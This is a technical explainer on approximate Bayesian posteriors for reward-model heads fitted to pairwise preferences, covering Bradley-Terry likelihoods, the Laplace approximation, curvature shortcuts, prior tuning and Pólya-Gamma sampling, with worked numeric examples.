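# Approximate Bayesian inference for reward heads trained on pairwise preferences

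## Why a Bayesian reward head has no exact posterior

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single score, r(x, y), which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers use these scores to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design: a language model processes the prompt and answer together, and a small linear layer turns its final hidden state into one number. That hidden state is the feature vector φ(x, y), typically a few thousand numbers long, and the linear layer is the reward head. With head weights w, the score is

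r(x, y) = wᵀφ(x, y).

People rarely supply the scores themselves. An annotator sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one, so the data consist of triplets: a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Substituting p = eʳ and dividing through by the winner's strength gives

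P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function.

For a linear head, the difference in rewards is wᵀδ, where δ = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) is the feature difference. The likelihood of n independent comparisons is then the product of σ(wᵀδᵢ) over all n, so fitting the head is logistic regression on feature differences.

The features are essential because reward data contains far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for every answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward data, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. One comparison can inform the scores of other answers only through the shared weights w.

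Ordinary training produces a single weight vector, which gives each answer one score but doesn't show how much data supports it. A predicted win probability of 0.5 may mean that people have compared similar answers a hundred times and split evenly, or that nobody has compared anything similar. The first case is noise in people's choices, which more data will not remove. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and is the kind that matters when deciding what to ask annotators next or how far to trust a high score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes both uses, including penalising uncertain rewards to guard against overoptimisation.

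A Bayesian head keeps a probability distribution over the weights w. It multiplies a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and precision λ (a variance of 1/λ for each weight) by the likelihood to obtain the posterior, which has no closed form. The main methods for handling this are the Laplace approximation, Pólya-Gamma augmentation, variational last layers and Laplace over LoRA adapters.

Even an exact posterior would cover only uncertainty about w within the Bradley-Terry model. That model can be wrong, since no set of scores can represent cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the model is wrong, maximum likelihood training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The posterior should therefore tighten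 around that nearest model as data accumulate, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the model fits well.

### Numeric scores: the case with an exact answer

Suppose annotators gave numeric ratings instead. Let rating tᵢ equal wᵀφᵢ plus Gaussian noise of variance s². The log posterior is then, up to a constant,

−(λ/2)‖w‖² − ∑ᵢ (tᵢ − wᵀφᵢ)²/(2s²).

Every term is quadratic in w, and a density whose logarithm is a downward-curving quadratic is a Gaussian. Collecting the quadratic and the linear terms gives its parameters:

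precision A = λI + ∑ᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ/s², mean m = A⁻¹b, with b = ∑ᵢ φᵢtᵢ/s².

The covariance matrix is Σ = A⁻¹. (Below, Σ means this covariance unless it has an index, as in ∑ᵢ, which is a sum.) A prior is conjugate to a likelihood when the posterior stays in the prior's family, as it does here.

Conjugacy brings practical benefits that are easy to take for granted. A and b summarise the whole dataset. For a head with 4,096 weights they hold about 8.4 million distinct numbers, whether there are a thousand ratings or a million. A new rating t for an answer with features φ changes the posterior in one step:

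m becomes m + Σφ(t − mᵀφ)/(s² + φᵀΣφ),

Σ becomes Σ − Σφφᵀ​Σ/(s² + φᵀΣφ).

The second line does not contain t, so we know how much a rating will reduce the uncertainty before anyone gives it. Choosing the next question therefore takes little computation.

Suppose a single weight has the prior N(0, 4), so λ = 1/4, and we observe three ratings of 2 for answers with φ = 1 and s² = 1. Updating exactly on each rating in turn raises the precision from 0.25 to 1.25, 2.25 and then 3.25, and the mean from 0 to 1.60, 1.78 and then 1.85. The final standard deviation is 1/√3.25, about 0.55.

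### Where comparisons break the formula

With comparisons in place of ratings, the log posterior becomes, again up to a constant,

−(λ/2)‖w‖² + ∑ᵢ log σ(wᵀδᵢ).

Since log σ(z) = z − log(1 + eᶻ), each comparison contributes a linear piece and a logarithmic piece. The linear pieces add up to wᵀ∑ᵢδᵢ and cause no difficulty. The logarithmic pieces are not quadratic, and the second derivative makes this plain. For log σ(z) it is −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which equals −1/4 at z = 0 and fades towards zero on either side. The curvature of the negative log posterior is therefore

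H(w) = λI + ∑ᵢ σ(wᵀδᵢ)(1 − σ(wᵀδᵢ)) δᵢδᵢᵀ.

The log density of a Gaussian has the same Hessian everywhere. The Hessian of the log posterior changes with the weights w if any feature difference δ is nonzero, so a single comparison with nonzero δ makes the posterior non-Gaussian.

The University of Edinburgh course note *Bayesian logistic regression* describes each observation as softly carving away half of the weight space. Its example multiplies a standard normal prior by the likelihood of one observation, σ(10 − 20w). The product is close to the prior for negative w and close to zero for most positive w.

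The data also no longer have a fixed-size summary. Each term log(1 + exp(wᵀδᵢ)) has its own direction and steepness, and terms with different δ do not merge into one the way quadratics do, so an exact treatment has to keep every feature difference. Even the curvature at the best weights has to be recomputed from all the data whenever those weights change. *RewardUQ* notes this computational burden for active learning, where new comparisons keep arriving.

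The lack of an exact posterior adds computation when ranking school essays, as in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* by Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026). To value each possible next comparison, they need the posterior that would follow from each of its two outcomes. Computing these posteriors by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of simulating draws from a distribution, would take 90 separate runs for 10 essays and 380 for 20. With numeric ratings, one application of the update above would replace each run.

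Then there is the normalising constant. To turn the product of prior and likelihood into a probability distribution one must divide by

Z = ∫ N(w; 0, λ⁻¹I) ∏ᵢ σ(wᵀδᵢ) dw,

and this integral has no closed form. For one weight, a sum over 25 evenly spaced points is ample. The same grid for ten weights has about 10¹⁴ points. (The integral really has as many dimensions as there are linearly independent feature differences, which helps only when comparisons are very few.) Predictions need a second integral, the average of σ(wᵀδ) over the posterior for a new pair. That one would lack a closed form even if the posterior were Gaussian.

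Each term in the sum for H(w) is positive or zero in every direction, so the curvature is never less than λ. The log posterior is therefore strictly concave and has exactly one peak, the MAP estimate, which standard convex optimisation can find.

Fang and colleagues point out that when an item wins every comparison, its maximum-likelihood score goes to infinity, and that a ridge penalty (the term a Gaussian prior adds to the log posterior) restores a unique finite solution. Without a prior, reward heads often have the same problem. If a head has more weights than there are comparisons and the feature differences are linearly independent, some weight vector w predicts every choice correctly, and scaling up w always raises the likelihood.

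A Beta prior is conjugate for the win probability of one isolated pair, so the posterior is exact. For example, a uniform prior followed by three wins gives Beta(4, 1), with mean 0.8. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) builds a reward model on Beta distributions, but one network has to supply the probabilities for all pairs. The true posterior is again intractable, so the method fits an approximation to it.

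The choice of link function depends on an assumption about annotators. Sun and colleagues show that the logistic function follows if the difference between annotators' biases towards the two answers has a logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian, the result is the probit model, which replaces σ with the normal distribution function Φ. A Gaussian prior is not conjugate to the probit likelihood either. After one win with δ = 1, the prior N(0, 4) becomes a skew-normal distribution with mean 1.43 and skewness 0.45. After n comparisons, the normalising constant is the probability that n correlated Gaussian variables are all positive, which has no general formula.

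### Three wins and one weight

A case small enough to solve by brute force gives the approximations something to aim at. There is one weight w with prior N(0, 4). Annotators make three comparisons, each with δ = 1, and the answer with the larger feature wins all three. The posterior is proportional to

exp(−w²/8) · σ(w)³.

Numerical integration gives Z ≈ 0.273, the prior probability of three straight wins. The posterior has mean 2.05 and standard deviation 1.34. Averaging σ(w) over the posterior gives a probability of 0.83 that the same side wins a fourth comparison, up from 0.50 before any data, 0.70 after one win and 0.78 after two.

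These figures are consistent with each other. The derivative of the posterior density must integrate to zero, so the posterior mean must equal 12 times the probability of a loss in the fourth comparison, and 12 × 0.171 = 2.05.

The distribution is skewed to the right, with a skewness of 0.39. Its peak is at 1.76, its median at 1.96 and its mean at 2.05. The skew also affects the tails, which matter more for decisions. The exact posterior puts 4.7% of its mass below zero, where the losing side would be the better one, and 7.1% above 4.11, which is as far above the mean as zero is below it. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation puts 6.2% in each tail.

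A Bayesian reward head has no exact posterior because of the shape of σ(w)³, the likelihood of three wins given the weight w. Below zero, it falls off roughly like e³ʷ, because three wins would be surprising if w were strongly negative. Above about 4, it is nearly flat, since three wins are almost certain whether w is 5 or 8, and only the prior makes larger weights less probable.

That flatness also explains why using a single best weight gives overconfident predictions. Evaluating σ at the peak gives 0.85 and at the mean gives 0.89, but the correct probability is 0.83. The probability is already high at the centre, so larger weights can raise it only a little, while smaller weights lower it much more.

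This skew decreases with more data. In a second example from the University of Edinburgh note, 500 labels inform one weight, and the posterior is almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian. A reward head with thousands of weights may have plenty of comparisons overall and still have many directions in which the effective number of comparisons is closer to three than to 500.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

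The data provide no information along some directions. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves every difference, and so every Bradley-Terry probability, unchanged. When annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. In a linear head, this happens because any part of φ that the two answers share cancels out of δ. The likelihood is flat along any direction orthogonal to every δ in the data, so the posterior along that direction is the same as the prior.

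The variance of a single reward, φᵀΣφ, therefore mixes what the comparisons have taught with whatever the prior assumed about directions they never touched. The variance of a difference between two answers to one prompt is δᵀΣδ, and the shared part drops out of it. Written out for answers a and b, it is

Var(r_a − r_b) = Var(r_a) + Var(r_b) − 2 Cov(r_a, r_b).

Jayasinghe and colleagues use this form, covariance included, when they compute the probability that one essay is better than another.

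The covariance between two rewards can account for most of the variance of each. If we extend the example with a second weight, also with prior N(0, 4), on a feature that equals 3 for both answers, then answer a has features (3, 1) and answer b has (3, 0). Their difference is δ = (0, 1), so the three wins carry no information about the new weight. Its variance stays at 4 and contributes 9 × 4 = 36 to the variance of each reward. Each reward is therefore very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 6.15 for a and 6.00 for b, but the standard deviation of their difference is still 1.34, and the posterior probability that a deserves the higher reward is still 95%. Treating the two rewards as independent would put the standard deviation of the difference at 8.59. Reducing the new weight's prior variance from 4 to 1 would roughly halve the standard deviation of each reward without any new comparisons.

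*RewardUQ* warns that ensembles, which measure uncertainty by the spread among several separately trained heads, can show needlessly large standard deviations because each head may settle on its own additive constant. To counter this, it adds a penalty that pulls rewards towards zero. For all its methods, including the linear Bayesian head, it forms an interval around each answer's reward and bounds the win probability by comparing the top of one interval with the bottom of the other. It counts a prediction as confident only if the two intervals do not overlap.

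In the two-weight example, intervals of one standard deviation on each answer's reward would bound the win probability between 0.00004 and almost exactly 1. An interval of one standard deviation on the difference in rewards gives 0.67 to 0.97. The example deliberately exaggerates the shared feature, and the size of the effect in a real reward model depends on how much two answers to the same prompt have in common. A smaller multiplier would narrow the separate intervals equally for pairs that share most of their features and pairs that share almost none.

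## The Laplace approximation at the reward head

The posterior over the head weights has a single peak, the MAP estimate, and its logarithm is nearly quadratic close to that peak. The Laplace approximation extends that quadratic everywhere, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. The method dates from the eighteenth century. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) credit MacKay with proposing it for neural networks and point out that ordinary training already finds the peak. Developers can therefore add the approximation to a finished reward model by computing only the curvature at the peak. Last-layer Laplace applies the approximation to the final layer alone and keeps the rest of the network frozen.

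### From the peak to a Gaussian

Fitting the MAP weights means minimising the negative log posterior,

L(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² − ∑ᵢ log σ(wᵀδᵢ).

This is logistic regression on feature differences with a ridge penalty and no intercept. Write ŵ for the minimiser and pᵢ = σ(ŵᵀδᵢ) for the probability it gives to the choice that annotators actually made. Setting the gradient to zero gives

λŵ = ∑ᵢ (1 − pᵢ) δᵢ,

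so each comparison contributes its feature difference in proportion to the probability that the fitted model still gives to the wrong outcome.

A second-order expansion around ŵ has no linear term, since the gradient is zero there:

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), with H = λI + ∑ᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) δᵢδᵢᵀ.

The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)). Exponentiating the quadratic gives a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹, which is the Laplace approximation.

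Newton's method for finding ŵ computes the matrix H at every step, so it also gives the covariance, which is H⁻¹ at ŵ. In the example of three wins and one weight, where λ = 1/4 and every δ = 1, the estimate moves from 0 to 1.50, then 1.75, then 1.76. At w = 1.76, p = 0.853 and H = 0.25 + 3 × 0.125 = 0.626, so the standard deviation is 1/√0.626, or 1.26.

The derivation assumes that the optimiser has reached the peak. If training stops early, the linear term is not zero and the Gaussian has the wrong centre. *RewardUQ* trains its Bayesian head for a single pass through the data. When the network is frozen and its features are stored, there is little reason to stop the fit before it converges.

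### Which comparisons add curvature

Comparison i raises the precision along δᵢ by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)‖δᵢ‖². The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variance of a coin flip that comes up heads with probability pᵢ. It is largest when the model cannot predict the outcome and almost zero when the model is nearly certain of it.

| Reward difference ŵᵀδ | Win probability | Weight p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed to match one tie |
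|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 38 |

The last column assumes feature differences of equal length. Longer differences add more precision in themselves, but they also tend to bring larger reward differences, which reduce it. If δ grows while its direction and ŵ stay fixed, the added precision rises until the win probability reaches about 0.92, then falls. An exact tie between two answers with nearly identical features adds very little precision.

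Reversing the outcome of a comparison flips the sign of δ, which changes neither δδᵀ nor p(1 − p). The outcome therefore affects H only by moving the peak of the posterior, where H is evaluated.

### Predicting a new comparison

For a new pair with feature difference δ, the approximate posterior makes the reward difference Gaussian, with

mean m = ŵᵀδ and variance s² = δᵀH⁻¹δ.

Here s² is the variance of the reward difference, not the rating noise of the earlier regression example. Daxberger and colleagues note that this step is exact for a last layer, whereas applying Laplace to a whole network usually also requires a linear approximation to the network. *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, 2024) applies the Laplace approximation to a small Bradley-Terry network in this way to model chemists' preferences.

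The win probability is the average of σ over that Gaussian, and this average has no closed form. The usual remedy replaces σ(z) with Φ(z√(π/8)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The factor √(π/8) gives both curves the same slope, 1/4, at zero. The average of Φ(az) over a Gaussian is exactly Φ(am/√(1 + a²s²)). Setting a² = π/8 and changing Φ back to σ gives

P(win) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)).

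MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992), proposed averaging a classifier's output in this way and called the effect "moderation". *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) applies the same factor to each class when there are more than two. Daunizeau's *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) replaces the coefficient π/8, about 0.393, with a fitted value of 0.368, and *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the better value depends on the range of means and variances.

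For a fourth comparison in the three-win example, m = 1.76 and s² = 1.60. The formula gives 0.799 with π/8 and 0.802 with 0.368, while numerical integration over the same Gaussian gives 0.797. Swapping between σ and Φ adds little error here.

A probit model avoids the swap because its link is already Φ. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) models a user's choices between language models this way. Under its Laplace posterior, the win probability is Φ(d/s), where d is the difference between the two mean utilities and s is a standard deviation that includes the noise in choices and the covariance between the utilities.

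Smoothing moves every probability towards one half but never across it, because the square root is positive. The predicted winner is therefore the same as under the MAP weights, so accuracy on held-out pairs cannot improve.

The formula matters most for pairs unlike the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that a classifier with a single set of weights can become arbitrarily confident far from its data, and that a Gaussian over the last layer is enough to prevent this. The one-weight example behaves the same way. At δ = 10, the MAP weight gives a win probability within about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of 1. Under the Laplace approximation, m and s grow together as δ increases, so the smoothed probability never exceeds 0.90. Under the exact posterior, the win probability also has a limit, 0.95, which is the posterior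 probability that w is positive.

The laplace-torch library, by Daxberger and colleagues, automates all of this for reward models. Its example fits a network on pairs, adds the Laplace approximation, tunes the prior precision, and returns a separate mean and variance for each answer. Users still have to compute δᵀH⁻¹δ to get s² for a pair.

### Why the Gaussian misses to the left

After three wins, the Laplace approximation's mean is too low (1.76, against 2.05 for the exact posterior) and its standard deviation is slightly too small (1.26 against 1.34). It also underestimates the probability of a fourth win (0.80 against 0.83). It assigns 8.2% probability to the losing side being better, compared with 4.7% under the exact posterior, and 3.2% to values above 4.11, compared with 7.1%.

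All of these errors come from the posterior's skew. The curvature of the negative log posterior is 1.00 at w = 0, 0.63 at the peak and 0.27 at w = 5. For a Gaussian this curvature is constant, and the Laplace approximation matches it to the value at the peak. The true density falls faster than the Gaussian to the left of the peak and more slowly to the right, so its mean is to the right of the Gaussian's mean, which is at the peak.

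The MAP weight alone predicts 0.85 for the fourth comparison, which is 0.02 too high. The smoothed prediction is 0.03 too low, so the correction overshoots and makes the error for this pair slightly larger. Error theory covers how quickly such errors shrink as comparisons accumulate.

### Dropping the curvature weights

Every new choice moves ŵ and so changes every term of H, which is inconvenient when annotators keep supplying comparisons. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose which pairs to label by the size of δᵀH⁻¹δ. Their theoretical algorithm uses the weighted H. Their practical one replaces it with

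V = λI + ∑ᵢ δᵢδᵢᵀ,

on the grounds that V is cheaper to update: each labelled pair adds one term and nothing else changes. *RewardUQ* adopts the same shortcut for its Bayesian head.

Setting every weight to 1 treats each comparison as a numeric rating of the reward difference with noise variance 1. This overstates how informative a comparison is, because its true weight is at most 1/4, which corresponds to a noise variance of at least 4. The shortcut therefore shrinks the standard deviation by half or more in directions where the data dominate the prior, and has no effect in directions about which the comparisons provide no information.

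With three wins, V = 3.25 and the standard deviation falls from 1.26 to 0.55, the same as with three numeric ratings. The probability that the losing side is actually better drops to 0.08%, about a sixtieth of the exact 4.7%. But the predicted probability of a fourth win is 0.84, closer to the exact 0.83 than the full Laplace prediction of 0.80. The two errors happen to offset each other, so a test based only on average win probabilities would rank the worse posterior higher.

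Das and colleagues correctly remark that their theoretical guarantee still holds after the change of matrix, but the guarantee is loose enough to allow for the change. They define κ as the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the pairs and weights they allow, and their proof bounds the uncertainty under H by √κ times the uncertainty under V. (The V in their proof has κλ in place of λ, but the inequality also holds with λ.) If reward differences can reach 5, κ is about 150 and √κ about 12. The correct Laplace standard deviation may then be from 1 to 12 times the one from V, depending on the direction.

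Multiplying all intervals by a constant can correct their overall size but not their relative sizes. Suppose a head has three weights, each with prior N(0, 4), and the answers in each compared pair differ by 1 in a single feature. Annotators split 50 to 50 over 100 comparisons on the first feature and 99 to 1 over another 100 on the second, and they never compare answers that differ on the third.

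| | Split 50–50 | Split 99–1 | No comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation from H | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.00 |
| Standard deviation from V | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Twice the standard deviation from V | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.00 |

Doubling the intervals corrects the one for the first weight, but leaves the second at less than a third of its proper width and makes the third twice as wide as it should be. Scaling every interval by the same factor doesn't change how pairs are ranked for labeling, but losing the difference in uncertainty between the first two weights does. Under H, the second weight is much less certain than the first, because 99 wins out of 100 show that it is large but not how large.

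A constant weight of 1/4 would be a better shortcut than a weight of 1, and just as easy to update. It would give 0.20, 0.20 and 2.00 here, and 1.00 for the three-win example. Existing code for V can produce the same result if λ is quadrupled and the resulting standard deviations are doubled.

### What a full covariance costs

Whether a shortcut is worthwhile depends on how much computation the exact Hessian H requires. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) list three obstacles to using the Hessian of a whole network: it needs a full pass over a growing dataset, its size is the square of the number of parameters, and it may not be positive definite. They therefore compute the exact Hessian only for the final layer, which has about 512 parameters in their reward model. For a linear head with a Gaussian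 prior, the Hessian is always positive definite, and the other two obstacles are small.

Take a head of width 4,096 and 62,000 comparisons, about the size of the UltraFeedback training set that *RewardUQ* uses.

- **Memory.** H has 16.8 million entries, which take 67 MB at four bytes each or 134 MB at eight. Eight is safer when λ is small, because the largest and smallest eigenvalues can then differ by many orders of magnitude. The stored feature differences take about 1 GB at four bytes.
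- **Building H.** The sum takes about 10¹² multiplications, or half that if the code exploits symmetry. Hardware that sustains 10¹³ per second needs about a tenth of a second.
- **Factoring H.** A Cholesky factorisation, which writes H as a triangular matrix times its transpose, takes about 10¹⁰ multiplications. Nobody needs to form H⁻¹ explicitly.
- **Each prediction.** The variance s² takes one triangular solve, about 8.4 million multiplications, against 4,096 for the score itself. A language model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly a thousand times as many for every token it reads.

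An incremental update of V⁻¹ takes about 34 million multiplications per comparison, some 15,000 times fewer than rebuilding H with symmetry, but both computations are small. Das and colleagues collect labels in batches, and before each batch their algorithm evaluates the uncertainty of every candidate pair. For 62,000 candidates, the solves needed for this take as much computation as rebuilding H from 62,000 comparisons. Das and colleagues also suggest keeping the feature differences in memory, which is all that a rebuild requires. The weights would matter computationally for a much wider head, or for a system that had to update after every choice, but for batches at this width the saving from using V does not seem worth the distortion.

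### Setting the prior precision

The prior precision λ affects both the peak and the curvature, and its value must be the same in both. The derivation above uses the summed loss, as Daxberger and colleagues do, but machine-learning code more often averages the loss over the n data points. Minimising the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖² is the same as minimising the summed loss plus (nλ/2)‖w‖², so the effective prior precision is nλ.

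The equations in *RewardUQ* mix the two conventions. The paper finds the mode from an averaged loss with penalty λ, but then adds λI to a summed Hessian. With n = 62,000 and λ = 0.01, which is within the paper's search range of 0.001 to 0.1, the mode corresponds to a prior precision of nλ = 620, while the spread corresponds to a prior precision of 0.01. In a direction without data, the standard deviation per unit of feature is then 10, whereas a prior precision of 620 would give 0.04. In the three-win example, the same mismatch would move the peak from 1.76 to 1.04 and leave the prior's contribution to the curvature at 0.25. Using nλ in the Hessian or summing the loss in the fit would remove the mismatch.

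If the released code follows the printed equations, the missing curvature weights make intervals too narrow where comparisons are plentiful, and the small λ makes them too wide, relative to the fitted mode, where comparisons are scarce. *RewardUQ* multiplies the standard deviations of this head by 0.5 and those of two other methods by 2. The 0.5 multiplier may compensate for the intervals that are too wide, but it also narrows the others. This affects how to interpret the held-out results for this head.

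As for the value of λ, Daxberger and colleagues describe two common approaches. One is to try several values and keep the one with the best log-likelihood on held-out data. The other is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the normalising constant Z and needs no held-out data. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, give the standard Laplace estimate. For a head with d weights it reads

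log Z(λ) ≈ ∑ᵢ log pᵢ − (λ/2)‖ŵ‖² + (d/2) log λ − ½ log det H.

The first term rewards fit, the second penalises large weights, and the last two together penalise a posterior much narrower than the prior. At λ = 1/4 the three-win example gives Z ≈ 0.267, close to the exact 0.273. MacKay lists advantages over cross-validation: the objective is not noisy, and its gradient can be used to tune many such constants at once, for instance a separate precision for each group of weights.

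With very little data, the estimate of λ is unreliable. After three straight wins, the exact marginal likelihood keeps rising towards one half as λ goes to zero, so it has no maximum. The Laplace approximation to it has a maximum at λ ≈ 0.008, a prior standard deviation of 11. A common procedure that alternates between refitting ŵ and updating λ with the fit held fixed settles at 0.14. The estimate is more reliable for a real head, because thousands of weights share one λ.

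If no comparison provides information about a direction, its precision stays at the prior value. The last two terms of the formula then cancel in that direction, and more data of the same kind cannot help. Held-out comparisons that miss the same directions are also uninformative about them. The variance in those directions is extrapolated from the directions that annotators did compare, and it is largest when the reward model scores unfamiliar answers.

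Pal and Rai raise a further difficulty. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by some factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the λ that maximises the marginal likelihood. In their smallest example, which has two weights in sequence, their formula gives λ = 0.41 when both weights and the ratio of summed squared inputs to noise variance equal 1. Doubling one weight and halving the other gives λ = 0.22 for the same function. To fix this, they rescale the network to a standard form before fitting the approximation.

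A reward head on frozen features has a version of this problem. Many language models multiply each feature by a learned gain just before the final layer, and a larger gain with a proportionally smaller head weight gives identical rewards. A single λ gives every head weight the same prior, so it implies a wider prior on the contribution of features with larger gains. Retuning λ can fully compensate for a change in the gains only if they all change by the same factor. Standardising the feature differences before fitting is a simple way to remove the dependence on the gains.

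## Pólya-Gamma augmentation: exact sampling and a fast variational version

Unlike the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian, Pólya-Gamma augmentation leaves the posterior unchanged and adds an auxiliary random variable ω for each comparison. Given these variables, the logistic likelihood is Gaussian in the weights, so the exact formulas for numeric ratings apply again. Alternately drawing the variables and the weights produces samples from the true posterior. A faster method replaces each variable with its average and approximates the posterior with a single Gaussian.

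### The logistic function as an average of Gaussians

The method comes from Polson, Scott and Windle (2013), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*. For a comparison with reward difference z = wᵀδ, their identity is

σ(z) = ½ exp(z/2) · E[exp(−ωz²/2)],

where the average runs over ω with the Pólya-Gamma distribution PG(1, 0). This ω is a positive random variable with mean 1/4, built from infinitely many independent exponential variables gₖ of mean 1:

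ω = (1/2π²) ∑ₖ gₖ/(k − ½)², for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The weights in this sum make E[exp(−ωt)] equal to 1/cosh(√(t/2)). Setting t = z²/2 turns the average in the identity into 1/cosh(z/2), and ½ exp(z/2)/cosh(z/2) equals σ(z).

For any fixed ω, the term inside the average is exp(z/2 − ωz²/2). Completing the square shows that this is the likelihood of a numeric rating, as if an annotator had rated the reward difference at 1/(2ω) with noise variance 1/ω. As ω increases, the rating becomes smaller and more precise. The logistic function combines these likelihoods over all values of ω.

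The identity also covers pairs that several people have judged. If b annotators compare the same two answers and a of them choose the first, the exponent z/2 becomes κz with κ = a − b/2, and ω follows PG(b, 0), the distribution of the sum of b independent PG(1, 0) variables. Reward data usually has one judgment per pair. In that case, if the winner is always listed first, a = b = 1 and κ = 1/2 for every comparison.

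Polson and colleagues also show that, given z, ω follows a PG(1, z) distribution, whose density is the PG(1, 0) density multiplied by exp(−ωz²/2) and rescaled. The mean of ω is then tanh(z/2)/(2z), which equals 1/4 at z = 0 and shrinks as the reward difference grows in either direction.

### The Gibbs sampler

A Gibbs sampler explores a joint distribution by drawing each group of unknowns in turn from its distribution given all the others. Here there are two groups, and both distributions are known exactly. Starting from any weight vector w, each sweep has two steps:

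1. For every comparison i, draw ωᵢ from PG(1, wᵀδᵢ).
2. Compute P = λI + ∑ᵢ ωᵢδᵢδᵢᵀ and m = P⁻¹ ∑ᵢ δᵢ/2, then draw a new w from the Gaussian with mean m and precision P.

The vector ∑ᵢ δᵢ/2 is constant, so code can compute it once. The annotators' choices enter directly only through this vector, because step 1 and P, like the Laplace Hessian, do not depend on the sign of δ.

The sampler is exact in the sense that if w follows the true posterior before a sweep, it still does afterwards, because each step draws from a correct conditional distribution. From any other starting point, the distribution of w only approaches the true posterior as the number of sweeps grows. A finite run therefore has two sources of error. The early sweeps depend on the starting point, and later draws are correlated, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws. Both errors shrink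 with more sweeps, unlike the error of a Laplace approximation, which running longer does not reduce.

This guarantee requires exact draws of ω. Polson and colleagues obtain them without truncating the infinite sum. Their algorithm proposes a value from simpler distributions and then accepts or rejects it, with an acceptance probability of at least 0.99919. It has no settings to tune, and their R package BayesLogit implements it.

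Each sweep draws w from a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on the current ω's. The posterior is the average of these Gaussians, so it can be skewed. In the example with three wins and one weight, the Gaussians' variances average 1.37 and their means have a variance of 0.41. These add up to 1.78, the variance of the exact posterior. The correlation between successive draws of w is 0.41/1.78, or 0.23.

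*Synthetic Priors* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives a small example of run length. It fits a logistic model with two coefficients to simulated clinical trials of 300 patients, running 10,000 sweeps and discarding the first 3,000. The remaining 7,000 were equivalent to about 3,600 independent draws for one coefficient and 4,400 for the other. The paper encodes expert opinion in its prior as imaginary observations, which enter the sampler as extra rows of data. For a reward head, these could be made-up comparisons whose outcome a developer considers obvious.

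To predict a new comparison, one averages σ(wᵀδ) over the stored draws. This needs neither a Gaussian assumption nor MacKay's formula.

### The variational version

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It finds the member of a chosen family of tractable distributions that has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior. This is equivalent to maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log of the normalising constant Z.

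In the Pólya-Gamma model, a convenient family treats w and the ω's as independent. The best distribution for each ωᵢ is then PG(1, cᵢ), and the best distribution for w is the Gaussian from step 2 of the sampler with every ωᵢ replaced by its mean. The algorithm repeats two updates until nothing changes:

- P = λI + ∑ᵢ θᵢδᵢδᵢᵀ and m = P⁻¹ ∑ᵢ δᵢ/2, where θᵢ = tanh(cᵢ/2)/(2cᵢ);
- cᵢ² = E[(wᵀδᵢ)²] = (mᵀδᵢ)² + δᵢᵀP⁻¹δᵢ.

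Each update increases the ELBO or leaves it unchanged, so there is no step size to choose.

These updates are older than the Pólya-Gamma distribution. Jaakkola and Jordan published them in 2000, having derived them from a quadratic lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log σ(z) ≥ log σ(c) + (z − c)/2 − tanh(c/2)(z² − c²)/(4c).

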